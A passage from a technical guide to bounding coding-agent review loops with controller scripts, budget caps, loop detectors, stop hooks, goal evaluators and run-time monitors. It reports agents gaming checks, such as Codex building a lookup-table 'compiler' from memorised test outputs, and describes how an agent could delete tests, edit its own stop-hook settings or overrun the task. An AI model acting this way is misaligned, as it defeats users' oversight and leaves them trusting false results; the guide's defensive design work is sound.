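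A third option is to make the agent print the count and the condition before it continues:

> Round 4 of 5. Blocking findings: 3, 1, 0, 0. Clean in a row: 2. Stop: yes.

A correct line gives the model what it needs to decide, and the log then shows whether an overrun came from a miscount.

The closest evidence comes from McMillan's sessions. In the 10 per cent of sessions where the agent mentioned the marker rule without being asked, it complied for 72.0 per cent of functions, compared with 62.8 per cent in the rest. This is only a correlation, and whatever made the agent mention the rule may also have made it comply. A required line can also be wrong. In the customer service tests, most of the mid-task stage tags from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were wrong.

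The line stating the rule should be short. In Martin's test, a prompt that made Opus 5.5 reason in a written scratchpad interfered with the model's built-in reasoning. On three support tickets, the model wrote its tool call in its reasoning and never executed it.

### Giving a reason and permission to stop

Anthropic also advises explaining why an instruction exists, so that the model can apply it to cases the wording doesn't cover. Its example is a ban on ellipses, which works better with the explanation that a speech program will read the text aloud and can't pronounce them. For the review loop, the reason might be that edits after the last review reach the user unchecked. No controlled evidence here shows that giving a reason improves compliance. McMillan gave one in every condition, so had no comparison. A badly chosen reason could weaken the rule. If the user says the cap exists to save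 time, an agent might conclude that a quick sixth review does no harm.

The prompt can also explicitly allow the agent to finish with doubts. OpenAI's guide for GPT-5 includes a sample prompt that allows at most two tool calls and tells the model to answer "even if it might not be fully correct". OpenAI calls this an escape hatch and says it makes a short search easier for the model to accept. The review rule could likewise tell the agent to stop even if it suspects further problems and to list them in its final message. The agent could then report a remaining doubt instead of starting another review. OpenAI doesn't publish a comparison of results with and without the clause.

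### One prompt for each step

The user can also split the procedure into separate prompts. In the first, the user asks for a review and forbids edits. In the next, the user asks the agent to fix the blocking findings and forbids another review. The agent then doesn't have to count rounds or remember the stopping condition, because the user does both.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5 performed best when developers gave each separate task its own turn, but gives no figures. Anthropic says its current models handle most multi-step work without being given each step separately, and recommends splitting the work mainly to inspect intermediate results or enforce a fixed sequence. Its standard example is a draft, a review of the draft and a revision, each in a separate call to the model.

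Separate prompts keep the agent within the five rounds only if it does nothing beyond the step in each prompt. An agent might still fix a bug during a review, or review its own fix before reporting back. But such a lapse affects one step, and the user can spot it before sending the next prompt. This method requires someone to be there to send each prompt.

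## Letting ordinary code count the rounds and end the loop

A short script can send the prompts in place of a person. It calls the model once for each review and once for each set of fixes, keeps the count in variables, and checks after each review whether to call the model again. Counting to five is deterministic, and Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) recommends scripts for deterministic steps because running one costs less than having the model reason through the step.

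### A controller for the five-round review

The whole controller fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
clean = 0                          # clean reviews in a row

for round in 1 to 5:
    reply    = call_reviewer(request, code)
    findings = parse(reply)        # a malformed reply is an error
    blocking = findings marked as blocking
    save(round, findings, hash(code))

    if blocking is empty:  clean = clean + 1
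    else:                  clean = 0

    if clean == 2:  exit "passed"
    if round == 5:  exit "limit reached", blocking

    if blocking is not empty:  call_fixer(blocking)
```

The reviewer has to return its findings as a list in a fixed format, for example:

`{"findings": [{"blocking": true, "test": "test_empty_cart", "problem": "crashes on an empty cart"}]}`

The script counts the entries marked as blocking. It also tracks the round number and ends the loop, so a mistake by the model about which round it is or whether to stop can't do any harm.

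Suppose the reviews report 3, 1, 0 and 0 blocking findings. After round one, `clean` is 0 and the script calls the fixer with the three findings. After round two, `clean` is still 0 and the script calls the fixer with the one finding. Round three has no blocking findings, so `clean` rises to 1 and the script skips the fixer and starts another review. Round four has none either, so `clean` reaches 2 and the script exits with "passed" after four reviews and two calls to the fixer. The agent has no way to start a fifth review.

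Because the script calls the fixer only after a review with blocking findings, the code can't change between two clean reviews unless the reviewer edits it. Anthropic's kit lets a developer block the reviewer's editing tools. A reviewer with command-line access could still change a file, so it is safer to compare a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the code) before and after each review.

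The easiest mistake is to let the parser turn an unreadable reply into an empty list, because a review that crashed then counts as a clean one. This could happen with Anthropic's kit when a reviewer hits its own limit and returns no final text, so Anthropic tells developers to check the type of result before reading it. The script can retry a failed review, but the retries need a limit too, or they can also loop endlessly.

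### What the controller guarantees

The script runs at most five reviews and calls the fixer at most four times, whatever text the model produces. It also exits in the right round for the findings it receives, whether that round is early or late. Compaction can't change the count because the counters are outside the context window. An agent can no longer invent a fourth review in its closing message, because the script makes each call itself and saves the reply.

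A script that ends the loop doesn't guarantee that the reviewer's findings are right. A reviewer can return an empty list without checking the code properly, or mark a crash as non-blocking, and the script will count the review as clean either way.

The controller also doesn't limit what happens inside a round. The fixer is an ordinary agent with its own turn, and it may review its fix three times or tidy up a neighbouring file before it hands back control. It could also keep working long after its patch is correct, as agents did in the study of termination lag, while the controller's log shows a loop that followed all its rules.

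Some controllers enforce only the upper limit. A tutorial on freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, builds one that allows five model calls and 15,000 tokens. Those limits prevent a long overrun, but the controller returns "success" as soon as the model ends a reply normally, so the model can still stop too early. The five-round controller prevents both problems, because it calls the reviewer again after the first clean review even if the model's output indicates that the work is done.

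### Caps on round trips, time and money

A time limit on each call keeps a single round from running indefinitely. It also limits the whole run, since the controller makes at most nine calls. If the script ends any call that reaches ten minutes, the model can work for at most ninety minutes in total.

Each kind of cap misses some runaway loops and stops some good work.

| Cap | What it can miss | When it is a false alarm |
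|---|---|---|
| Round trips | One command that runs for an hour | A large change that takes many file reads before the first edit |
| Time | A fast agent that spends a lot in a few minutes | A slow test suite or an overloaded model provider |
| Money | A cheap model that loops all night | A long transcript that makes every call expensive |

Each call processes the whole transcript again, so cost rises faster than the number of calls. If every call adds 100 tokens, ten calls process 5,500 tokens in total and twenty calls process 21,000. A separate budget is therefore useful even when the script already limits the number of calls.

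A token budget is harder to enforce exactly than a limit on the number of calls. The freeCodeCamp tutorial checks both limits before each model call, on the grounds that a check afterwards comes too late. This works for its five-call limit, because the sixth call never starts. But a run that has used 14,000 of its 15,000 tokens passes the check, and the next call can then use 5,000, bringing the total to 19,000. To stay strictly within the budget, the controller would have to reserve the maximum number of tokens the next call could use before making it.

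Anthropic describes the same problem in its own budget cap. Claude Code can count the cost of a reply only after it arrives, so a run can exceed the budget by the price of one reply, plus whatever any subagents (helper agents started by the main agent) spend before they stop. The cap on round trips can also fail to end a run, because if a user's message is still queued when the agent reaches the cap, Claude Code starts a new turn for that message and counts from zero again. Spending keeps adding up across turns, so the budget cap is the better limit for a whole conversation.

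A time cap can also stop the fixer halfway through an edit. The controller should save the code before each call to the fixer so it can give the user the last complete version.

### Detecting a loop that makes no progress

A cap applies whether or not the work is going well. A no-progress detector is meant to catch a stuck agent sooner by checking for repetition. OpenHands has one that is on by default and can halt the run. It triggers when the same action gives the same result four times, when the same action leads to an error three times, or when two actions alternate for six cycles. It also checks for three messages in a row with no input or progress, and for repeated errors about context window size.

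The hard part is defining "the same". OpenHands ignores timestamps and identifiers but compares the model's stated thought along with the command. An agent that repeats a failing command but words its thought differently each time might therefore escape detection.

OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, compares only the inputs of tool calls by default. Its detector counts a repeat when the model has seen a call's result and makes the same call again, even if it has called other tools in between. This could easily cause false alarms in programming, where an agent normally runs the same test command after each edit. The developer has to exempt that command or change the rule for which calls count as the same. PraisonAI, which makes a framework for building agents, warns of a similar problem when an agent has good reason to keep checking whether a job on a server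 has finished.

OpenRouter also lists cases its detector misses, including repeated calls that each carry a new timestamp and the same idea in different words. Rewording would matter in a review loop, because a reviewer seldom describes a finding the same way twice. Comparing the failing test named in each finding is better than comparing the descriptions.

The five-round controller already saves a hash of the code at every review, so it can detect the agent that adds a check for empty input, removes it and adds it again. If the hash after a fix matches an earlier version that had blocking findings, the loop has gone in a circle. That isn't always a reason to stop, because the fixer may be right to undo a mistaken repair and try something else. Stopping at the first repeat would end the run before it could try the better repair. If a fix leaves the hash unchanged, the fixer may be stuck or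 may have rejected the finding as wrong.

A controller could also stop the loop when edits shrink, for example when the last two fixes each changed fewer than five lines. Avala AI's documentation describes an agent that stops after three round trips with minimal output. This kind of rule works badly for code, where changing `<` to `<=` can fix a serious bug. It also fails to stop an agent that rewrites a whole module back and forth. In *Self-Improving Coding Agents*, Osmani (2026) suggests ending a loop after five iterations without a new commit. His agent commits only when the checks pass, so this rule would also stop an agent that needs six attempts to fix a hard bug.

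After an alarm, OpenRouter's detector can block the repeated call, stop the run or hand the next step to a stronger model. According to OpenRouter, a model can keep requesting the call forever if the detector only blocks it. A cautious choice for a review loop would be to bring in a stronger model or a person at the first alarm and stop the loop at the second.

### Stopping when the text stops changing

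In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, Sahil Shrivastava combines several of these signals in one controller. One model writes an answer, a second criticises it and the first revises. After each draft, the controller applies these tests in order:

1. Stop if the critic has approved.
2. Stop if the meaning has barely changed for k rounds in a row.
3. Stop if the measured quality has not improved.
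4. Stop if the round number has reached the cap, T_max.

For the second test, a small program turns each draft into a vector e, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between one draft and the next is

d = 1 − cos(e_t, e_{t−1}),

which is 0 for two vectors that point the same way. Shrivastava set the threshold at 0.06 and k at 2. In one of his examples, the distances were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop ended at the fourth draft instead of the sixth.

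The proof that the loop ends within T_max rounds depends on the fourth test, so the placement of that test matters. The paper's simplified code always continues after the first draft, before checking the cap, so with a cap of one it would permit a second draft if the surrounding loop didn't also count to T_max. The order of steps has a less obvious flaw. The loop returns the draft written after the one the critic approved, which is like approving one version in a code review and merging the next.

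Shrivastava tested the method on 60 questions from HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions whose answers combine facts from several texts. He used a small model with 8 billion parameters and did not test programming tasks. The table compares each rule with always running six rounds. Quality is a score between 0 and 1.

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens used | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
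| Critic approves | 6.0 | no change | no change |
| Meaning stops changing | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| All four tests | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Always one round | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |

The distance test saved 38 per cent of the tokens with no detectable drop in quality, although the scores were too noisy to rule out a small loss. A plain cap of three rounds saved more and did no worse. The critic on its own never ended a run early. The full set of tests ran the fewest rounds of the three adaptive rules but cost more than twice as much as the baseline, because another model had to score every draft.

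Shrivastava points out that short answers gain little from revision, so rewriting may be worth more in other tasks. The distance is also a poor fit for code, because it measures meaning in text and a one-character repair barely changes it. Test results are more direct evidence, and the "twice passed" rule already uses them.

### Starting each round with an empty context

A controller can continue one long session or start a new one for every call. The best-known version of the second approach is the "Ralph" loop, named after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*. Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, gives its purest form as one line of shell script:

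`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

This loop repeatedly starts a new agent session with the same prompt file. The agent reads a plan and a set of specifications from files, does the most important item, updates the plan and exits. Huntley insists on one item per loop because, in his experience, results get worse as the context window fills up. He accepts that reloading the specifications every time is wasteful.

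That one line has no stopping condition. HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph* uses Huntley's word "overbaking" for what happens when nobody ends the loop. In one case, the agent added unrequested support for post-quantum cryptography. Later versions usually add a limit. A script in an Apache Software Foundation project accepts a maximum number of iterations, but its build mode has no limit by default. Osmani's sample script ends the loop when the agent's output contains a fixed completion phrase. Because the model controls whether the loop stops early, he also adds a limit, such as 50 iterations or three hours.

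Starting each round with a fresh context clears false assumptions that were never written down, but mistakes in the files survive every restart. Wojcik (2026), in *I mostly stopped using Ralph*, contrasts the shell loop with a plugin that carries a bad assumption from the second iteration into all the later ones. When Huntley's agent was building a programming language, one specification defined the same keyword in two conflicting ways. Huntley took a month to notice, and the loops had wasted much of their work on it.

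The loop also loses any decision that the agent doesn't record. Osmani describes four places to keep such records:

- the commit history, which shows what changed
- a log of what each iteration tried
- a task list with the status of each item
- an AGENTS.md file with lessons for later iterations

None of these automatically preserves the reasons behind a choice. Huntley therefore has the agent explain in each test why the test matters, so that it doesn't delete the test in a later session. He also found that in new sessions the agent sometimes searched the code, missed an existing feature and built it again.

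In the review loop, the information lost between rounds is usually that an objection has already been answered. Say the round-two reviewer objects to a missing check, and the fixer finds that another function already performs it, so it changes nothing. A new reviewer in round three sees the same code and may well raise the same objection, and this can repeat until the loop reaches its cap. A file of settled findings would prevent this, but the reviewer would then start from the fixer's opinion of its own work and might accept a bad reason for changing nothing.

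### When the reviewer is wrong

Two clean reviews are weak evidence if the reviewer is often wrong. If each review is independent of the others, a simple calculation shows how much the rule can compensate for the reviewer's errors.

On faultless code, let a reviewer raise a false blocking finding 30 per cent of the time. The earlier formula then gives the chance that the loop is still going after each round:

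| After round | Chance of no two clean reviews in a row |
|---|---|
| 2 | 51.0% |
| 3 | 36.3% |
| 4 | 21.6% |
| 5 | 14.1% |

The last row is the chance of reaching the cap, worked out above. The first row is perhaps more worrying, because in 51 per cent of runs at least one of the first two reviews raises a false alarm, and the controller sends the fixer to change code that needed no change.

Suppose the code has one real defect, which a review misses 30 per cent of the time. A rule that requires one clean review lets the defect through 30 per cent of the time. If the fixer repairs the defect once a review finds it, a rule that requires two clean reviews lets it through only when the first two reviews both miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, of the time.

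Requiring more clean reviews lowers one risk and raises the other. With a cap of five rounds and a fixer that always succeeds:

| Clean reviews required in a row | Faultless code reaches the cap | Loop accepts a defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 30% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 9% |
| 3 | 45.1% | 2.7% |

The last column depends heavily on how often the fixer repairs the defect. If it never does, each extra round adds another chance of two misses in a row, and over five rounds the loop passes the faulty code 27 per cent of the time. A controller can reduce this risk by keeping the test that exposed the defect and not exiting with "passed" while that test fails.

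Reviews by one model are unlikely to be independent. Each one starts with the same training and usually the same prompt and code, so a bug that the model doesn't understand in round three will probably escape it in round four as well. In the extreme case, the reviewer always finds 70 per cent of defects and never finds the other 30. Its miss rate is still 30 per cent, but the second review catches nothing that the first one missed, and the loop accepts 30 per cent of defects instead of 9. For anything in between, with a miss rate m and a correlation ρ between two reviews, the chance that both miss is

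m² + ρ · m · (1 − m).

At m = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, that is 19.5 per cent, or about twice the figure for independent reviews.

The loop can make matters worse, because the fixer keeps changing the code until this particular reviewer has no objections. The venture capital firm a16z describes the same effect with tests. In the SpecBench benchmark, agents routinely passed the tests they could see and failed hidden tests that combined the same features. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

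A separate reviewer removes one source of shared error. The Japanese IT company Classmethod warns that a model scoring its own work tends to miss its own bugs, and Anthropic recommends a second agent with a fresh context because the first agent's reasoning can't influence it. The advice is plausible, but Anthropic gives no figures for it, and a second copy of the same model still has the same blind spots. A different model, or a reviewer that has to run the code, should share fewer of them.

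The 30 per cent in these examples is an assumption, not a measured error rate for AI code reviewers. In the nearest measurement, by Luo and colleagues, agents' own checks missed about 39 per cent of wrong solutions to command-line tasks. At that rate, two independent checks would both miss a defect about 15 per cent of the time. Mohsin and colleagues found that repeated audits brought no gain over a single attempt, which suggests that a real second check can help much less than this calculation implies.

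A team can measure its own reviewer by planting one known bug in each of 100 changes and having the reviewer check every change twice, in separate sessions. If each pass misses about 30 bugs and only 9 escape both, the reviews are close to independent. If 25 escape both instead, the second review adds very little. With 100 changes, the team can estimate a 30 per cent miss rate only to within about nine points either way, but that is enough to tell these two cases apart.

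## Checks that run when the agent tries to stop

A controller decides when the agent stops. In an ordinary interactive session the agent decides for itself, but the harness can check that decision before the turn ends. The check may be a script, a call to a second model or an audit by the agent itself.

### How a stop hook works

In Claude Code, a user can set up such a check as a stop hook. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the hook runs when the main agent finishes responding, even if the agent only answered a question. It doesn't run if the user interrupts the agent or an API error ends the turn.

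The harness gives the hook a JSON record with the agent's closing message, the location of the transcript, the working directory and a list of background tasks. The list helps the hook detect when the agent has only paused to wait for a long test run.

If the hook has no objection, it exits without output and the turn ends. To send the agent back, it prints a decision and a reason:

`{"decision": "block", "reason": "One clean review in a row, two needed. Run the review again."}`

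Claude Code then continues the conversation and shows the model the reason. A specific reason may work better than the original rule did, as specific feedback often did in the study of contribution rules.

Claude Code has two safeguards against endless blocking. The `stop_hook_active` field indicates that the agent is already continuing because of a stop hook, so the script can check it and stop blocking. The harness also overrides the hook and ends the turn after eight continuations in a row, but that count resets whenever the agent calls a tool, even to run a command that fails. If the hook's condition can't be met, an agent that keeps calling tools could therefore work indefinitely unless the script keeps its own count or the user has set a budget.

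A broken stop hook lets the agent stop. This can happen when the hook returns the wrong exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes. Exit code 2 blocks the stop. Exit code 1 usually signals failure on Unix systems, but Claude Code treats it as a fault in the hook and lets the agent stop, unless the hook also returns a valid JSON decision. A hook that only runs the tests and returns their exit code of 1 therefore lets the agent finish while tests are failing. For many other hooks, the `onFailure` setting can make a crash block the action, but it has no effect on stop hooks because the agent can't repair a hook that won't run.

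### A stop hook for the five-round review

The hook needs a reliable record of the reviews. It could count them in the transcript, but Claude Code writes that file with a delay, so the count may miss the latest review. A safer method is to give the agent a command, here called `run-review`, that starts a separate reviewer and logs the number of blocking findings and a hash of the code. The agent can't add a review to the log just by claiming that one took place, although it could still edit the log if it has an unrestricted shell.

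When the agent tries to stop, the hook reads the log and follows the first line that applies:

1. If the user hasn't started a review loop, let the agent stop.
2. If the last two reviews were clean and the code still has the hash recorded in both, let the agent stop.
3. If the log contains five reviews, let the agent stop and warn the user about open findings or unreviewed edits.
4. If the hook has sent the agent back three times since the last review, let it stop and warn the user that the loop is stuck.
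5. Otherwise, send the agent back with the current count and the next step.

The first line is necessary because a stop hook in a settings file applies to every session in its scope. If that line were missing, the agent would have to start a review even to answer an unrelated question. The fourth line covers cases that Claude Code's own cap doesn't catch, such as a `run-review` command that crashes every time the agent calls it.

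Suppose the reviews report 3, 1, 0 and 0 blocking findings, and the agent writes its closing message after round three. The hook finds only one clean review and sends the agent back. The agent runs the fourth review, which is also clean, and tries to stop again. The second line now applies, and the turn ends in round four, as it should.

But the agent might start a fifth review straight after round four instead of trying to stop. The stop hook runs only when the agent ends its turn, so it can prevent a premature stop but can't end an overrun like this one.

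### Hooks that refuse further work

To end an overrun, the harness has to act while the agent is still working. Claude Code can run another kind of hook, `PreToolUse`, before each tool call. In the example, this hook would read the same log whenever the agent called `run-review`. If the stopping condition already held, the hook would deny the call and tell the agent to write its final report.

If the hook denies only the review command, the agent can still edit files or write a review without calling a tool. The hook could also deny the editing tools, but a shell command can change a file too. Claude Code can filter hooks by the content of a command, but Anthropic calls this filter best-effort and recommends the permission system for strict prohibitions.

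A stricter option is `PostToolBatch`, a hook that runs after a group of tool calls finishes and before the next call to the model. If the hook returns a block, the loop ends. In the example, a block after the fourth review would prevent the agent from starting a fifth or making another edit. The agent also couldn't write a closing summary, so the hook's message to the user would have to report the result.

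| Hook | When it runs | What it can do for the five-round rule |
|---|---|---|
| `Stop` | When the agent ends its turn | Require another review |
| `PreToolUse` | Before a tool call | Refuse another review or edit |
| `PostToolBatch` | Between tool results and the next model call | End the loop at once |

The hooks should share the same code for testing the stopping condition. Otherwise, the stop hook may require a review that the `PreToolUse` hook blocks.

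These checks also need a way to tell when a new task begins, or the old log will block later work. A separate command for starting a review loop can mark that point. Clearing the log at every new prompt could reset the count halfway through a loop, because Claude Code also runs its prompt hook for scheduled tasks and for reports from background subagents.

### A second model as the judge

Writing a hook takes some programming, but the `/goal` command does a similar job from one sentence. The user types a condition, and the agent starts working toward it at once. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes the command as a wrapper around a stop hook that asks a model instead of running a script.

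Each time the agent finishes a turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, by default Haiku on Anthropic's own service. This evaluator returns one of three verdicts with a short reason:

- "Not yet met" sends the agent back to work with the reason as guidance.
- "Met" clears the goal.
- "Impossible" also clears the goal, but Claude Code records it as failed.

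The evaluator reads only the conversation and can't run the tests or open a file. Anthropic therefore recommends a condition that the agent's own output can demonstrate, such as "`npm test` exits 0".

Anthropic documents no default limit on the turns, time or tokens that a goal can use. Claude Code counts the turns and shows the number to the user, but to limit them, Anthropic suggests adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. The agent reports its progress against that clause and the evaluator judges it from the conversation, so two models apply the cap instead of ordinary code.

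A few events end or pause a goal without a verdict. Claude Code stops the loop if the agent makes no tool calls for several consecutive turns, and clears the goal after errors the user has to fix, such as an exhausted credit balance. None of these events limits an agent that keeps making tool calls, so anyone who leaves a goal running overnight should also set a budget that the harness enforces.

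For the review loop, a condition might read "`run-review` has reported no blocking findings twice in a row, with no edits in between, or five reviews have finished". If the agent ends its turn after the first clean review, the evaluator should make it continue. But the evaluator can't prevent a fifth review within a single turn because, like every other stop hook, it runs only when the agent tries to stop. It may also miscount if compaction has reduced the earlier reviews to a summary.

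### Codex lets the working agent decide

OpenAI's Codex has a command with the same name. *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) dates the command's release to 30 April 2026 and its general availability to 21 May. The user again states an outcome, and Codex continues across turns until it achieves that outcome. The two commands differ mainly in who judges the result.

In Codex, the agent that does the work also marks the goal complete. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* says the continuation prompt first requires an audit, in which the agent compares the goal with concrete evidence, such as changed files, test results or benchmark output. The agent mustn't mark the goal complete just because it is probably done. The decision is still the agent's judgement. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* tells users that Codex stops when it is "confident" that it has reached the stopping condition.

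In Codex, only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear a goal, or mark its budget as used up. When the agent reaches the budget limit, it should stop substantive work and summarise what remains. OpenAI says this doesn't count as completing the goal. The budget is optional, according to 60ke's reading of the source code in *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, so a user who wants a cap has to set one.

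Codex also breaks off an idle loop sooner. If it starts a turn automatically and the agent makes no tool call during that turn, Codex doesn't automatically start another. The goal remains unfinished, but the agent can't keep producing text about it without doing any work.

Bamboo, a small open-source project, combines both approaches. According to its source code documentation on docs.rs, a site for Rust packages, the agent uses a tool modelled on the one in Codex to declare the goal finished or blocked. A separate evaluator then checks the claim before the run stops.

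| Feature | How the agent signals that it is done | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code stop hook | It ends its turn | A script or model chosen by the user |
| Claude Code `/goal` | It ends its turn | A small model that reads the conversation |
| Codex `/goal` | It marks the goal complete | The same agent |
| Bamboo | It calls a completion tool | A separate evaluator |

Codex users can add an outside check with a stop hook. *Codex CLI Hooks After GA* (Vaughan, 2026) describes one with the same "block" decision, reason and `stop_hook_active` field as Claude Code's, so the five-round hook should need few changes to work in Codex.

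### What each judge can see

A script can inspect anything a program can read, including exit codes, file hashes and the review log. It gives the same answer for the same inputs and doesn't depend on what the agent claims. But it checks only what its author thought to include, so it will accept a fix that passes the tests by deleting an untested feature. It can also reject correct code, for example when a test fails at random and the hook makes a finished agent keep editing.

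The `/goal` evaluator reads the agent's messages and the output of its commands, so it can catch an agent that claims success despite a failing test report, but not a missing feature that neither the agent nor any command has mentioned. It may also accept test results from before the last edit, because it has to work out the order of events from a long transcript. Anthropic's documentation gives no error rate for the evaluator.

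Claude Code offers a middle option, an experimental hook that starts a subagent. The subagent can read and search the files before deciding whether the agent can stop, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's description of the code. By default it has 60 seconds, compared with 600 for a script, which leaves little time to check a large change.

The working agent has the most information. It can read every file, run any command and recall why it made each choice, as long as the reasons are still in its context window. But any misunderstanding it has of the task carries over into the audit, and in the study of command-line tasks, agents' own checks often passed wrong solutions.

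A separate judge isn't always better. In *Done, But Still Working*, a fresh copy of the model saved less than a program that counted two passing test runs. No study compares all these judges on the same coding runs, so the choice of judge has to depend on the condition being checked. A script is suited to counting rounds and running tests, but deciding whether a change satisfies a sentence of the request usually requires a model or a person. Claude Code can run several hooks on the same event, so a user can combine a script with a model.

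### Passing the tests without building the system

A check can run correctly and still end the loop too early, because the agent can pass it without completing the task. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this problem for coding agents.

The benchmark has 30 tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent gets a written specification, starter code and visible tests. Each visible test checks one feature. Hidden tests combine these features but add no requirements beyond the specification. For an SQL database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query. A reference program passes every test, so each task is possible.

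The researchers, all at the company Weco AI, subtract the share of hidden tests passed from the share of visible tests passed:

Δ = s_visible − s_hidden

An outer program repeatedly called each agent to improve its code. The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. Almost all of them finished with near-perfect scores on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. With Claude Code, the average gap between visible and hidden scores was between 43 and 48 percentage points, depending on how the outer program chose which version to continue from.

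Larger projects had larger gaps. The largest gap on any task under 10,000 lines was 21 points, while on tasks over 25,000 lines it reached 100. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size. Size alone was a weak predictor, with an R² of 0.21. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so the newest ones may do better, but no model in the study eliminated the gap.

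The researchers call the whole gap "reward hacking", which means earning a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The term makes the behaviour sound more deliberate than it usually was. The most common failure was building each feature separately, with no shared structure. One SQL database passed all the visible tests but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join. A hurried human programmer could make the same mistake. A stopping condition based on the visible tests would end the loop whether the failure was deliberate or not.

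Deliberate exploits were rare, but the loop itself can favour them, as it did with the "compiler" that memorised its test inputs. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing C compiler, and stored the results in a lookup table. Its "compiler" passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The outer program chose the lookup table because its visible score was higher. A stop hook that required 90 per cent of the visible tests to pass would likewise have rejected the partly working compiler and let the agent stop with the useless lookup table.

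### Why a weak check makes the ending misleading

A loop with a stop hook ends in the first state that passes the check, whether or not the agent has done the task. Suppose that in each round the agent has a chance p of completing the task properly and a chance s of passing the check some other way. If these chances stay constant, the share of passed runs that are false is

s / (p + s).

With p at 10 per cent and s at 2 per cent, one pass in six is false. On a harder task, where p is only 2 per cent, half of the passes are false. The agent is no more likely to take a shortcut in any one round, but it has more rounds in which to take one before it finds the real solution. A passed check is therefore less reliable on harder tasks, which is where the user most wants a reliable check.

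Results from the outer loops in SpecBench are consistent with this. More rounds didn't reliably shrink the gap, and in several settings it grew. An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, found a clearer trend when agents optimised code for graphics processors. The visible score measured how fast one small piece of code ran alone, and the hidden score measured the speed of a whole training run. After ten steps, the share of tasks that improved on the visible score was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share that improved on the hidden score. After a hundred steps, it was 57.8 points higher. Some of this difference may be harmless, because speeding up a small piece of code may not measurably speed up the whole run.

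### Making the check harder to satisfy

More thorough visible tests had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the SQL database fell from 35 to 9 points, but that task has only eleven hidden tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. The researchers conclude that such tests help when the agent can do the work but hasn't had the right feedback.

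Even a large test suite can leave out a whole type of requirement. Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler passed all 900-plus programs in a well-known GCC test collection. On SpecBench it passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the hidden ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected. The GCC collection tested only valid programs, so nothing in the development loop had checked whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

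Hidden tests would have exposed the lookup table immediately, but they are useful only while the agent doesn't know what they check. If a stop hook names the failing test in its reason, the agent can work on that test until it passes, and after a few blocks the tests are no longer hidden. The hook can instead report only that hidden tests failed, but this gives the agent little to work with. It is cleaner to run the hidden tests once, after the loop has ended, and let a person decide what to do about a failure.

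The agent also mustn't be able to open the test files. A hook usually runs on the same computer as the agent, so the agent's shell may be able to read any test directory the hook can. Claude Code can send the hook's input to a web address, so a separate server can run the tests on its own copy of the code. But if that server is down, Claude Code lets the agent stop.

An agent can also delete a failing test or mark it to be skipped, so the visible test files need protection. A `PreToolUse` hook can deny edits to the test directory. A shell command might get around that hook, so the stop hook should also compare the test files' hashes with the originals or run the tests from a clean copy. These protections wouldn't have exposed the lookup table, because it passed unmodified tests.

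The hook also needs protection. A project can define its hooks in a settings file inside the repository, and Claude Code normally applies changes to that file during the session, so an agent that can edit the file could remove its own stopping rule. Anthropic offers a hook that can block such changes from taking effect. Administrators can also define hooks in managed settings, and a project's settings can't switch those hooks off.

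Requiring command output is most useful when the judge reads only the conversation. The agent can answer a condition such as "the tests pass" by simply claiming that they do. With "Run `npm test` after the last edit and show that it exits 0", the judge sees the harness's record of the command. The output can still mislead, for example if the agent has changed what `npm test` runs. A script that runs the original command itself doesn't rely on the transcript.

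Asking the agent whether it has exploited the check is much less dependable. In the appendix study, Zhao and colleagues had agents review their own history for signs of exploitation. They counted a run as reward hacking if it improved the visible score but not the hidden one. On the graphics tasks, a self-review after each new best score reduced the share of such runs from 78.5 to 59.1 per cent, but on ten algorithm problems it raised the share from 44.1 to 64.8 per cent.

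Reviews at random steps had equally erratic results. On the graphics tasks, they helped when they followed 15 per cent of steps, but not 10 or 20 per cent, a pattern that is probably due to chance. The self-review also left the visible score as the target, so an agent that admitted to one shortcut still had the same incentive to take another.

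## Monitors that step in during a run

By the time a stop hook runs, the agent may have worked on the wrong thing for forty steps. A monitor is a separate process that reads the agent's steps as they happen and either sends a correction or ends the run. A controller's no-progress detector is a simple monitor that checks only for repetition. A monitor built on a language model can also detect that the agent has ignored an instruction.

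### Wink: a reminder in the middle of the run

Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, describe a monitor at Meta, where thousands of developers use an internal coding assistant. To decide what it should look for, the researchers read hundreds of sessions that users had marked "Dislike". They found three classes of misbehaviour:

- Specification drift, in which the agent ignores an instruction or makes changes the user didn't request.
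- Reasoning problems, which in practice means infinite loops, such as three or more similar tool calls in a row.
- Tool-call failures, in which the agent keeps calling a tool with wrong arguments and doesn't adjust.

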